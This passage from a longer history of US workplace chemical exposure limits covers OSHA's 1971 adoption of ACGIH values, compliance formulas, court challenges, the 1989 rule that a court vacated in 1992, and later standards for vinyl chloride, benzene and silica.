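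Despite its closeness to industry, ANSI did not always set higher limits than ACGIH. Its averages for carbon tetrachloride, carbon disulfide and beryllium matched the values in ACGIH's 1967 booklet, and its limit for ethylene dibromide was 20 ppm, compared with ACGIH's 25. For benzene, ANSI allowed a 10 ppm average, with peaks of up to 50 ppm for no more than ten minutes in a shift, while ACGIH had only a 25 ppm ceiling.

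### From advice to command

Once OSHA had fixed its own tables, ACGIH's yearly revisions no longer affected what an employer had to do. For butyl alcohol, a solvent, OSHA limited average exposure to 100 ppm, the same as ACGIH's 1967 figure. By 1976 ACGIH had replaced its figure with a ceiling of 50 ppm, but the legal limit stayed at 100.

Federal rules used different editions of the list. OSHA's construction rule cited the 1970 edition instead of the 1968 one, so a builder and a factory worker could have different legal limits for the same substance. New Jersey kept its limits reasonably current simply by replacing one fixed list with another. According to the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Threshold Limit Values*, the state issued its own limits in 1963, replaced them in 1967 and later replaced them again with values from the 1970 list.

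ACGIH's instructions for using the limits also lost most of their force. In 1967 it had written that only people trained in industrial hygiene should interpret and apply the limits, and that good practice kept exposures below a limit rather than at it. It warned that temperatures above 90°F or very long working weeks might require adjusted limits, and said the limits were not meant to prove or disprove that a worker had an occupational disease. In its August text, OSHA instead wrote that exposure "shall not exceed" the figure in the table. It kept a smaller role for trained people by requiring a competent hygienist or other qualified person to approve the equipment and technical measures employers used to comply.

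The text also required employers to start with feasible engineering or administrative controls, such as better ventilation or less time near the source. They could rely on respirators and other protective equipment only where those controls could not reduce exposure enough.

OSHA inspected a mill in LaGrange, Georgia, in 1975 and cited its owner, the textile manufacturer Deering Milliken, for excessive cotton dust. The company challenged making the ACGIH values binding, arguing that they had been only advisory. The Fifth Circuit called their original status "irrelevant" because the contract rule had already made them mandatory and OSHA had simply kept them mandatory.

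When OSHA turned advisory ANSI language on scaffold guard rails into a duty, another appeals court refused to enforce that duty because section 6(a) did not allow OSHA to create a new obligation. OSHA had announced in May 1971 that it was adopting only the mandatory provisions of ANSI's standards. ACGIH's list consisted entirely of recommendations, but it could become law because the federal contract rule had already made it compulsory for some employers.

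Deering Milliken also objected to how OSHA measured the dust. The cotton limit came from a 1960 study of mills in Lancashire, England, which sampled the general air of the workrooms, while OSHA's inspectors used samplers that workers wore. The court accepted that a different method of measurement could change a limit even if its number stayed the same. But the personal samplers collected 20% less dust, so OSHA's method favoured the company, which was over the limit by either method.

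### How to calculate compliance

For most substances the August text limits the average over an eight-hour shift:

E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) / 8

C is the concentration during one part of the shift, and T is the length of that part in hours. The result, E, must not exceed the limit for the substance. A "C" beside a name in the table instead marks a ceiling, which exposure may not exceed at any time. In the May table, for example, the 500 ppm limit for vinyl chloride was a ceiling.

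A second formula applies when workers breathe several substances at once:

Eₘ = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Here each C is the concentration of one substance and each L is its limit. The sum must be no greater than 1.

Suppose a worker breathes acetone at 800 ppm for four hours and at 200 ppm for the other four. The average is (800 × 4 + 200 × 4) / 8 = 500 ppm, half of acetone's 1,000 ppm limit. During the same shift the worker also breathes an average of 60 ppm of methyl ethyl ketone, whose limit is 200, and 30 ppm of xylene, whose limit is 100. The employer meets each of the three limits, but the mixture formula gives 500/1,000 + 60/200 + 30/100 = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the employer is in breach. Cutting the acetone average to 400 ppm would bring the sum to 1.

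### Senco Products and the missing exception

OSHA cited Senco Products over a mixture of these same three solvents after an inspection in May 1979. Senco challenged the formula itself, which ACGIH had put in an appendix to its list as guidance. Neither the contract rule nor OSHA's May 1971 text specifically mentioned the formula, and OSHA first printed it that August. An administrative law judge accepted Senco's argument that OSHA had turned a suggestion into a requirement, and dismissed the case.

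In *Senco Products, Inc* (1982), a majority of OSHRC reversed that decision. It held that OSHA's rule came from the contract rule, which had made ACGIH's advice compulsory. The contract rule referred to concentrations "specified" in the ACGIH booklet, and the majority took this to include the method for calculating them, wherever it appeared. The majority also said that separate limits make little sense in many workplaces without a way to combine them.

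But OSHA had left out an exception. ACGIH's appendix told users to treat effects as additive unless they had good reason to think otherwise, for instance because the substances damaged different organs. A mixture covered by the exception would ordinarily exceed its limit only if at least one substance exceeded its own. If the exception applied in the worked example, the employer would compare 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 with 1 separately, and would comply.

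The majority decided that OSHA could not use section 6(a) to remove the exception, because removing it would impose a stricter duty than the contract rule had. OSHA therefore could not enforce the formula against mixtures whose effects were not additive. The record did not establish whether Senco's three solvents had additive effects, so OSHRC sent the case back for further proceedings.

Chairman Rowland dissented. The contract rule prohibited excessive exposure to "any material or substance", and Rowland thought a reasonable employer would read that as a limit on each substance alone. He also argued that the missing exception invalidated OSHA's formula. In his view, the majority had in effect restored the exception that OSHA had deleted, because it enforced the formula only against additive mixtures, and the commission had no power to write rules.

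The majority had the better argument about health, since a worker's body takes in all the solvents together, but Rowland was more persuasive about notice. An employer could have read the whole contract rule without learning of the formula, which was in a private association's appendix. Both sides agreed that OSHA could not change the substance of what it adopted. OSHRC repeated this in *Smith Steel Casting Company*, although it allowed wording changes that did not add to employers' duties. OSHA therefore had to use the full section 6(b) procedure even for sensible corrections to the private text if they made those duties stricter.

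OSHA had adopted the rules without hearing objections, so some were raised years later in enforcement cases. The Fifth Circuit allowed Deering Milliken to challenge the 1971 procedure even though the company had missed the sixty-day period for contesting a new standard. The court reasoned that searching so many new rules for procedural errors in that time would have been very burdensome for employers. The Eighth Circuit had taken the opposite view, partly because endless procedural challenges could discourage employers from complying.

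### Was quick adoption better than none?

The adoption gave most American workers their first federal limits on chemicals in the air within months of the Act taking effect. OSHA could not have set 400 limits nearly that fast by considering each substance separately. By its own count, OSHA has since set new limits for only 16 agents as part of complete section 6(b) standards, and another 13 carcinogens are covered by standards without such limits. If Congress had required the full procedure from the beginning, many of the substances on the 1968 list would probably still have no federal limit.

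That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit. Without the list, OSHA might have written more limits of its own, and some states, such as New Jersey, already had limits. The Act also required employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and OSHA could have used that duty against the worst exposures. But it would have had to establish the hazard in each case, whereas an inspector enforcing a numerical limit needed only a measurement. In 1971, hundreds of imperfect limits were a considerable improvement on proving each hazard separately.

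The Senate committee made much the same argument, but it did not expect the limits to last. It conceded that the first standards "may not be as effective or as up-to-date as is desirable" and said it was essential that they be "constantly improved and replaced" as knowledge and techniques developed.

OSHA's power under section 6(a) to adopt old standards ended on 28 April 1973, but the standards it had already adopted stayed in force with no expiry date. From then on OSHA had to use the slower procedure to change them, and its one attempt to update the list as a whole failed in court. When OSHA announced a new consultation on the limits in 2014, it said that 95% had not been updated since 1971. They are still based largely on short-term effects and leave out newer research on chronic illness at lower exposures. Howard and Smith describe most OSHA standards, including those on other hazards,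 as section 6(a) standards based on science from the 1960s or earlier and widely regarded as obsolete.

Speed is therefore a good reason for adopting the limits in 1971 but a poor one for keeping them for decades. Congress could have allowed the same quick adoption but given each limit an expiry date, or required OSHA to review the list every few years. Either would have forced a decision about the old limits, although an expiry date might have left workers with no limit if OSHA failed to replace one in time.

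### The same list in other countries

In 1967 ACGIH had also advised countries not to adopt its list if their working conditions, substances and processes differed from those in the United States. Many used it anyway. According to Roach and Rappaport, it formed the basis of the official lists in West Germany, Britain, Japan, Sweden and other countries.

Countries that started from ACGIH's values could later change them. In August 1971, OSHA wrote a limit of 1 ppm for dimethyl sulfate into US law, a hundred times the limit West Germany adopted that year.

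## The failed attempt to update the whole list, 1989 to 1992

After April 1973, OSHA could replace a 1971 limit only by meeting conditions that nobody had applied to the original number. For toxic substances, section 6(b)(5) of the Act requires the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after regular exposure over a whole working life. As OSHA summarised the case law in 2014, a new limit must substantially reduce a significant risk of material harm. Employers must have the technology to meet it or be able to develop it, and the cost must not threaten an industry's long-term profitability or substantially change its competitive structure. OSHA must support these findings with "substantial evidence". Most federal agencies face an easier test, in which courts mainly consider whether a rule is arbitrary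 or capricious.

The requirement of a significant risk comes from a Supreme Court case about benzene. The 1971 limit, taken from ANSI, was an average of 10 ppm, and OSHA later cut it to 1 ppm. OSHA had evidence that benzene causes leukaemia and no evidence that any level was safe, so it chose the lowest level it considered feasible. The Court struck down the new limit in 1980. A plurality of the justices (the largest group that agreed on the reasons, though not a majority) held that the Act requires workplaces to be free of significant risks, not all risks. Before lowering a limit, OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing one and that the change would reduce it. It had made no such finding for 10 ppm. Lower courts have generally treated the plurality's reasoning as binding since a 1981 Supreme Court decision on cotton dust.

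The plurality gave two examples of what "significant" means instead of setting a number. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene kills one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk. OSHA turned the second example into a working rule. It treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant, but does not rule out acting on smaller risks.

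A risk of that size is almost impossible to notice in a single plant. Among 200 workers who all spent their careers at the limit, the expected number of deaths would be 0.2, so the "industrial experience" that ACGIH's committee often relied on could easily show nothing wrong. OSHA usually needs a quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how many workers would become ill at each level of exposure.

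The ruling also made existing limits harder to lower, because OSHA needed evidence of risk to reduce the 10 ppm limit, though it had needed none to adopt it in 1971. After two court defeats over benzene, OSHA did not issue a permanent standard for seven years, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

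### Changing the limit for one substance

To lower the limit for the solvent in the earlier example from 100 ppm to 25, OSHA would announce the project, often by asking for information in the Federal Register, and meet employers, unions and other interested groups. Its staff would estimate the risk at 100 ppm and at lower levels. If the rule is likely to have an economic impact of more than $500 million, outside scientists must review the analysis.

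Meanwhile the staff study feasibility, generally industry by industry. If printers, furniture makers and shoe factories all use the solvent, OSHA has to work out which controls would bring the air in each industry down to 25 ppm and whether that industry could afford them. Sometimes no source lists all the uses of a chemical, so staff or contractors visit plants, watch the work and sample the air all day. These visits are usually voluntary, so OSHA sees only plants whose owners agree. It can also survey employers, but designing a survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year.

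A presidential order requires OSHA to estimate the rule's overall costs and benefits, although the Supreme Court's cotton dust decision bars the agency from choosing the limit by weighing one against the other. If many small firms would face significant costs, OSHA must also consult a panel of their representatives, which adds about eight months. The budget office then reviews the draft before OSHA publishes a proposal. An administrative law judge presides over the public hearings and may let participants cross-examine witnesses. OSHA considers the evidence, revises the text, sends it to the budget office again and publishes the final rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

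GAO timed the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. The average was 7 years and 9 months, and more than half of that time passed before OSHA published a proposal.

| Period | Standards completed | Average months from start to final rule | Average months from proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
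| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| 1981–2010, including one standard from 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

These averages leave out the projects that OSHA had not finished. In 2012 it was still working on standards for silica, begun in 1997, and beryllium, begun in 2000. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that OSHA's process took about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's.

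The 15-month standard was OSHA's attempt to update the whole list of exposure limits, and a court later struck it down.

### The 1989 rule

By 1987 ACGIH recommended lower limits than OSHA's for 234 substances and had limits for more than 160 others that OSHA did not regulate. Since the early 1970s OSHA had completed only 13 rules under section 6(b), covering 26 substances. It estimated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades at this pace, and companies kept introducing new ones. In the spring of 1987 OSHA's director, John Pendergrass, began a project to revise the limits all at once.

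OSHA proposed the new limits in June 1988, accepted comments for 47 days, held a 13-day hearing and published the final rule on 19 January 1989. The rule covered 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212, created limits for 164 that had none, left 51 unchanged and raised the limit for one, carbon dioxide. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

To work this fast, OSHA simplified its analysis. For most substances it did not estimate how many workers would fall ill. If studies had found harmful effects at concentrations the old rules allowed, it declared the risk significant and chose a new limit by judgement. It often applied a safety factor, which put the limit some margin below the lowest level at which researchers had seen an effect, or below a level at which they had seen none. It surveyed 5,700 firms about feasibility but drew most of its conclusions for broad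 sectors of the economy. The analysis still summarized the health evidence for each substance and discussed more than 2,000 studies.

OSHA chose the substances from ACGIH's 1987–88 list, considering only those for which ACGIH recommended a stricter limit than OSHA's, or a limit where OSHA had none. About 90% of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's. OSHA justified relying on the list by saying that no other list was readily available as the basis for a rule on so many substances.

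### The limits that NIOSH considered too weak

*Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991) disputed that justification. It pointed out that NIOSH, which Congress had created to advise OSHA, had published numerical recommended limits for 160 substances. Rappaport had also co-written the 1990 critique of the TLVs.

OSHA had restricted the project to ACGIH's list by September 1987. NIOSH asked to take part that November and began attending meetings. The following spring, OSHA gave it six weeks to comment on the proposed limits. NIOSH brought more than 4,000 pages of testimony and documents to the summer hearings. *NIOSH Testimony on Proposed Rule on Air Contaminants* (Lemen, 1988) supported the effort but questioned some of the limits. NIOSH also wanted the rule to cover every substance for which it had a recommended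 limit. It accepted that OSHA had to limit the rule's scope, but noted that by OSHA's own account few of those substances were missing from ACGIH's list. OSHA submitted the final rule to the budget office largely unchanged.

Robinson and colleagues reviewed this testimony and found 98 substances for which NIOSH's data indicated that OSHA's final limits were too weak. NIOSH had recommendations for 59 of them, 50 of which were numerical. OSHA's limit was higher in all 50 cases, by a median factor of 2.5 and a mean factor of 71.4. The mean is much higher than the median mostly because of seven substances with factors of about 100 or more. The factor reached 1,000 for one group of PCBs and for insoluble compounds of hexavalent chromium. OSHA had also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommendations, because ACGIH had not evaluated them.

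Robinson and colleagues calculated these ratios only for substances on which NIOSH had objected that OSHA's limit was too weak, so ratios above 1 were to be expected, and they do not describe the 428 limits as a whole. Some of NIOSH's recommended limits dated from the 1970s, and NIOSH considered some of them outdated. NIOSH also based them on health without considering whether industry could comply, which OSHA would have had to determine separately. Still, the study shows that OSHA had another source for many substances and made little use of it. Only 14 of the 428 limits matched NIOSH's recommendation. A rule based on NIOSH's limits alone would have covered far fewer substances, so the obvious alternative was to use both lists.

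Robinson and colleagues thought feasibility explained OSHA's choice of TLVs. If TLVs already reflected what industry could achieve, as Roach and Rappaport had argued, OSHA could expect to show more easily that employers could meet them. Robinson and colleagues were inferring OSHA's motives, but their explanation fits the agency's statement that few if any of the new limits would force employers to develop new technology.

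### The appeals court's reasoning

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit heard their cases together. The industry challengers included steelmakers, mining companies, corn refiners and dry cleaners. They complained that OSHA had put too many substances in one rule, relied on general findings and allowed too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO argued that the same shortcuts had made the limits systematically too weak. It also objected that OSHA had used the ACGIH list, had not required air monitoring or medical examinations, and had given employers four years to install ventilation and other controls. The challengers contested the specific limits for only 23 substances.

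In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), the court accepted more of OSHA's approach than the outcome suggests. It held that OSHA could regulate many substances in one rule, use ACGIH's list to decide which ones to consider, and rely on ACGIH's advice as it would on any consultant's. OSHA could also leave monitoring and medical examinations for later. The court also found that OSHA had adequately explained why serious irritation of the eyes, nose and throat counts as a material impairment of health. But it held that each limit had to "stand independently", supported by the findings OSHA would have needed to set that limit in a separate rule.

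OSHA had not made those findings. For most substances it described some studies, announced a limit and asserted that the limit would reduce a significant risk. It based the limit for bismuth telluride on what appeared to be a single study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration. For aluminium welding fume it cited no study. It did not explain how it chose its safety factors, which varied from substance to substance. OSHA replied that scientists had no models for estimating the risk of most diseases other than cancer, but the court pointed out that OSHA had estimated such risks in earlier rules on lead and cotton dust.

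Some of the new limits could be criticized for the opposite reason, that they were too weak. OSHA itself estimated that, at the new limits, carbon tetrachloride would still cause 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers and vinyl bromide 40. Section 6(b)(5) would have allowed limits this high if OSHA had shown that lower ones were not feasible. OSHA said instead that it had lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis.

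The court discussed at length OSHA's limit of 25 ppm for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. The union thought perhaps 10 ppm was feasible, while the dry cleaners said even 25 was not. To show that dry cleaners could afford the 25 ppm limit, OSHA had compared their costs with the sales and profits of the whole "personal services" sector, which included funeral homes, barbers and photography studios. The dry cleaners claimed the real effect on them was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA had not studied feasibility for industrial degreasing, the chemical's other major use. The court said it could not tell from the record whether the union or the industry was right.

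The court vacated the entire standard, including the limits nobody had contested. The judges accepted that a combined rule might be the only practical way to revise so many limits, but said that Congress would have to amend the Act before OSHA could take these shortcuts.

The court's reasoning is easier to defend than its remedy. If each limit must stand on its own, the court could have struck down the contested limits and left the rest in force. Peg Seminario, the AFL-CIO's health and safety director, wanted it to do this, according to *Toxic Decision* (Knaus, 1992). She accepted much of the court's reasoning but called the outcome "extreme and unfortunate". The court said that the same flaws ran through the whole rule and that the substances it discussed were only examples. That may be true, but leaving the uncontested limits in force while OSHA repaired its analysis would have protected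 more workers in the meantime.

### The return of the 1971 limits

The 1989 rule kept the old limits in a column headed "Transitional limits", because employers still had to meet them while they prepared for the new ones. It provided that this column would remain in effect if a court vacated the new limits. When the Eleventh Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 1992, the government decided not to ask the Supreme Court for review. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) records that inspectors stopped enforcing the new limits on 23 March 1993 and went back to the old ones.

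Almost all of the 376 new or stricter limits therefore no longer applied, and most of the 164 newly regulated substances again had no specific federal limit. OSHA kept the new limit for grain dust because it had settled with the union and the grain trade. States that ran their own programmes could keep the 1989 limits, and some did.

The court had faulted OSHA for accepting 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at its carbon tetrachloride limit of about 2 ppm. The decision brought back ANSI's average limit of 10 ppm, five times as high. In the same notice that restored the old limits, OSHA said that many were out of date and did not protect workers sufficiently.

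### Smaller attempts and the 2014 request

OSHA next tried a much shorter list. In 1995 it began work with NIOSH on 60 priority substances, and it presented 20 of them at a public meeting in 1996. Almost everyone there agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan, and many objected to how it had chosen the substances. OSHA narrowed the list to seven, including perchloroethylene and manganese, and studied them for several years. It then dropped the project without proposing a rule. Exposure to some of the seven had fallen substantially since 1989, and industry had voluntarily reduced some exposures to safe levels. For others, OSHA would have needed substantial resources to finish the feasibility analysis.

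Congress could have given OSHA the authority the court said it lacked. A Senate bill pending in 1992 would have required OSHA to update the limits every three years based on NIOSH's recommendations, but the bill did not directly address the court's objections. The Act still did not require OSHA to revise old standards when GAO reviewed it in 2012.

In October 2014 OSHA asked the public for ideas. It had limits for about 470 substances, while the Environmental Protection Agency counted more than 7,600 chemicals that companies made or imported at a single site in amounts of at least 25,000 pounds. OSHA asked whether it could use simpler risk assessments for some chemicals, evaluate similar chemicals as a group, or concentrate its feasibility studies on the industries with the highest exposures. It also asked about methods that do not need a separate limit for each chemical, such as replacing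 hazardous chemicals with safer ones, or sorting chemicals into broad hazard groups and choosing suitable controls for each group.

OSHA did not propose any new limits in the request, and it warned that suggestions would be of little use unless they satisfied the Act's requirements. By 2026 no revision of the whole list had followed.

### Explanations for the standstill

The legal burden is the best-documented cause. Labor Department officials told GAO that the 1992 decision discouraged them from combining many standards again. OSHA's emergency power has not solved the problem. When workers face grave danger, Section 6(c) lets OSHA issue a temporary standard without the usual procedure, but OSHA must replace it with a permanent one within six months. OSHA issued nine temporary standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five at least in part. One of the blocked standards, issued for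 asbestos in 1983, would have prevented at least 80 eventual deaths by OSHA's estimate.

However, OSHA was already slow before the benzene ruling, and it can complete the same procedure faster when it has a deadline. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards that GAO studied, and those took an average of 4 years and 7 months, about half as long as the rest. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Congress exempted OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine. But a deadline also prevents an agency from putting a standard aside for something more urgent. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its standards for industrial sources of hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years, and it does not have to prove the risk from each listed pollutant before setting a standard.

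In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst Mendeloff argued that OSHA issued so few rules partly because its rules were so strict. OSHA usually sought the strictest limit that would survive in court, often cutting exposure by 90% or more. Such rules needed more evidence and provoked more lawsuits than moderate ones, and they made politicians less willing to support further rules. Strict rules could also be very expensive. Estimates of the cost per cancer death prevented ranged from less than $200,000 for OSHA's asbestos standard to $20.2 million for its arsenic standard.

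Mendeloff suggested comparing one new standard a year that cuts exposure by 95% with five that each cut it by 50%. If each of five chemicals kills 100 workers a year and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, the single strict standard prevents 95 deaths a year, while the five moderate ones prevent 250. The moderate approach would probably also cost less per death prevented, because the first reductions in exposure are usually the cheapest. Mendeloff admitted that the evidence for his claim about lost health benefits was much weaker than the conceptual argument.

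The 1989 rule came close to what Mendeloff had recommended, with hundreds of mostly moderate limits that employers could meet with existing equipment. It received wide support from industry and labour, which fits his argument. But moderate limits did not reduce what OSHA had to prove, and they left the agency open to the union's complaint that section 6(b)(5) required more protection wherever feasible. Mendeloff had foreseen part of the difficulty, warning that almost any dissatisfied firm could afford a lawsuit that would upset a compromise. The rule's failure therefore supports his view that the statute's strictness obstructs regulation, but it also shows that OSHA could not solve the problem by choosing milder limits.

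Industry had good reason to use the courts. Shapiro and McGarity's *Reorienting OSHA* contrasts OSHA with the Food and Drug Administration. A drug company needs approval to sell a new product, so it benefits from supplying information quickly. An employer facing a stricter exposure limit saves money for as long as the limit is delayed. By 1981 industry had challenged every major OSHA rule except one. Industry did not oppose every update, however, and in 2011 the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, supported revising the limits. But as the 1996 meeting showed, people who agreed that the list was out of date could still disagree on how to change it.

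The unions played a smaller part in the rule's defeat. Some of the court's criticisms came from the AFL-CIO's case, particularly those about carcinogens and the four-year delay. But industry had also challenged the lack of findings on risk and feasibility, so the court would probably have struck down the rule without the AFL-CIO's suit. Seminario's reaction suggests that the AFL-CIO had expected to win stricter limits for some substances while keeping the other limits.

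OSHA's own weaknesses made this worse. Shapiro and McGarity list seven heads of the agency between 1971 and 1988, with a vacancy before each successor took over. They also note that many of the government's workplace health scientists were at NIOSH, in a different department, and that the two agencies coordinated poorly. About five staff typically work on a new standard, but in the late 1990s nearly 50 people in OSHA's standards office worked on a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries. This delayed other standards, and Congress then cancelled the rule. Bingham, who ran OSHA from 1977 to 1980, began a list of obstacles to new standards with political pressure to deregulate. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* reports that partisan conflict derailed a mid-1990s attempt to set priorities.

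How much each cause contributed is uncertain, partly because OSHA kept poor records of its delays. GAO's Revae Moran told a Senate committee in 2012 that in some cases the auditors could not tell why a standard had taken so long. A scaffold rule had taken 19 years, and no document explained why. Experts told GAO that past defeats had made OSHA too cautious, but EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that agency officials denied trying to make standards "bulletproof", since they expected lawsuits whatever they did.

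### How much the original industry influence explains

Company influence on the TLVs helps explain why some of the 1971 limits were too high, but it explains little of why they weren't lowered later. ACGIH's committee lowered many of its own limits after 1968, even while staff from Dow and DuPont were working on the list. If industry influence over the committee had been the main obstacle to lowering the legal limits, ACGIH's own limits should have stayed the same too. The legal limits that came from other sources, including government surveys, were just as hard to change.

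The evidence from 1989 supports the same conclusion. Robinson and colleagues name 13 of the 98 substances on NIOSH's list as cases where Castleman and Ziem had found company influence on the TLV. That is about 13%, compared with just over a sixth of the whole TLV list. Documented company influence was therefore no more common among the limits NIOSH thought too weak, although much of the correspondence is missing and the 13 may not be a complete count.

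The burden of proof made industry's original influence last. A company that had persuaded the committee to keep a high limit in 1968 did not need to persuade anyone again after 1971, because OSHA then had to make the case for a lower one.

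## Limits that did change, and other limits used in place of the federal list

OSHA has met that burden of proof for a small number of substances. It counts 16 agents with new limits and another 13 carcinogens that it controls without a limit, mainly by requiring closed equipment and restricted work areas. Benzidine is one of the 13, according to Columbia University's *OSHA Substance-Specific Laboratory Air Standards*. The count of 16 probably dates from 2013, when OSHA first published it. OSHA added new limits for silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017, so about 18 agents now have new limits.

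Many of these changes are old. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, lists OSHA's permanent health standards by date. OSHA issued five of them in 1978, including those for arsenic, cotton dust and lead. The Supreme Court's benzene ruling came in 1980, and OSHA has not matched the 1978 pace since, apart from the 1989 rule that a court struck down.

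### Vinyl chloride

The 500 ppm ceiling for vinyl chloride lasted less than three years in OSHA's tables. In a 1959 letter published by EWG, an environmental advocacy group, a Dow scientist had already warned B.F. Goodrich to expect "rather appreciable injury" in people who breathed 500 ppm every working day.

On 27 September 1971, six weeks after OSHA published its revised tables, a 37-year-old man died of angiosarcoma of the liver. He had started work at Goodrich's plastics plant in Louisville, Kentucky, 15 years earlier. No more than 20 or 30 Americans a year developed this cancer, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*. A second man from the plant died of it in March 1973 and a third nine months later. The plant physician learned of the three deaths and told the company's management, then NIOSH.

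NIOSH informed OSHA on 22 January 1974, and OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) records what followed. At a hearing in February, OSHA heard that the Italian researcher Cesare Maltoni had produced the same cancer in rats at 250 ppm. On 5 April it used its emergency power to cut the ceiling to 50 ppm. Ten days later, a laboratory working for the chemical manufacturers' association reported angiosarcoma in 2 of 200 mice exposed to 50 ppm. In May OSHA proposed "no detectable level", as measured by instruments sensitive to 1 ppm. On 4 October, just before the six-month emergency standard expired, it set the limit at an average of 1 ppm, with no more than 5 ppm over any 15 minutes. By then ACGIH had lowered its own recommended limit only to 200 ppm.

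Company witnesses argued that nobody had found cancer below 50 ppm in people or animals. OSHA replied that it expected experiments with enough animals to show some tumours at lower doses, and that it could not wait for certainty while lives were at stake. Dow presented a study that had found no cancer in 335 workers over seven years of monitoring. The study left out many of the people with the longest exposure, a flaw similar to the one in DuPont's work on dimethyl sulfate.

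The harder question was whether plants could comply. Firms that shaped finished plastic employed more than 95% of the exposed workers, and most of these firms could already reach 1 ppm. OSHA admitted that none of the plants that made vinyl chloride gas and turned it into polyvinyl chloride (PVC) resin had yet reached that level, and its own consultant concluded that they could not do so with existing technology. OSHA called everyone's predictions about compliance "essentially conjectural" but set the limit anyway, expecting companies to develop the technology they needed. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975.

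So OSHA could use section 6(b) to cut a limit drastically in less than nine months. But vinyl chloride caused a cancer so rare that three cases in one plant were enough to suggest a link. If it had caused three extra cases of ordinary lung cancer, the plant physician would probably have had no reason to call anyone. OSHA also issued the rule without estimating how many workers would die at any given exposure. After 1980 it would have had to show that the risk was significant, though it might well have been able to, with at least 13 confirmed cases among exposed workers.

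### What companies predicted and what they spent

The Manufacturing Chemists' Association said that a vinyl chloride limit below 50 ppm would amount to "liquidation of a major industry", according to *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group. The Society of the Plastics Industry proposed a ceiling of 25 ppm and an average of 10 ppm, to take effect in October 1976. It also commissioned an economic forecast from the consultants Arthur D. Little. *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, an August 1974 article in the trade magazine *Electronic Packaging and Production*, reported that the consultants expected the loss of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion a year in production.

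Those figures describe what would happen if every PVC resin plant in the country shut down at once, not the cost of meeting a 1 ppm limit, so comparing them directly with what companies later spent would be unfair. The mistake was assuming that the plants would have to close.

OSHA's consultant estimated that compliance would cost about $1 billion. The Office of Technology Assessment found that companies spent $228–278 million, and that the main industries were fully compliant within 18 months. Companies mostly took the steps people had expected, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating the work. But within a year of the rule, one firm was also selling a process that no forecast had included. It stripped leftover gas from the resin, which lowered exposure and improved production.

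The same study compared forecast and actual costs for other rules. OSHA expected its cotton dust standard to cost textile makers $280.3 million a year, but they spent about $82.8 million. Foreign competition was already pushing the mills to replace old machinery, and the new machines produced less dust. Hospitals spent somewhat more than the $23.7 million a year OSHA had forecast for controlling ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas. Many chose to keep exposure well below the legal limit, partly because they feared lawsuits.

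Low spending on a rule can mean that companies did not comply with it, as happened with lead. OSHA estimated in the early 1980s that secondary smelters, which recover lead from old batteries, would need about $150 million in new equipment (in 1992 dollars) to meet the new limit. By 1994 they had spent no more than $20 million, largely because they had not done what the rule required. They had relied mostly on respirators and hygiene, and the air in most plants still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre, four times the new one.

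All these estimates came from OSHA or its consultants, not from the companies, and they cover only rules that OSHA judged feasible and went on to issue. They support the modest conclusion that once a limit is law, companies can find cheaper ways to meet it than anyone described at the hearings. No one knows how often that would have been true of the limits OSHA abandoned.

### Benzene, silica and beryllium

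Benzene took far longer. OSHA first issued its 1 ppm limit in 1978, but after the Supreme Court's ruling it did not reissue that average, with a finding of significant risk, until September 1987. In the meantime, employers could lawfully expose workers to an average of 10 ppm. OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, a table comparing old and newer values, shows that the 10 ppm average still applies to some industry segments that are exempt from the 1987 limit.

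Silica, the dust from cutting stone and concrete, scars the lungs and causes lung cancer. NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre in 1974. OSHA began work on a standard in 1997 and adopted the same figure in 2016, replacing formulas that worked out at roughly 100 micrograms in general industry and 250 in construction. Industry groups and unions sued. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected all of industry's objections and sent one question about medical protections back to OSHA. Nothing like the Goodrich deaths forced a decision on silica, and the change depended on OSHA staff working through the full procedure for 19 years.

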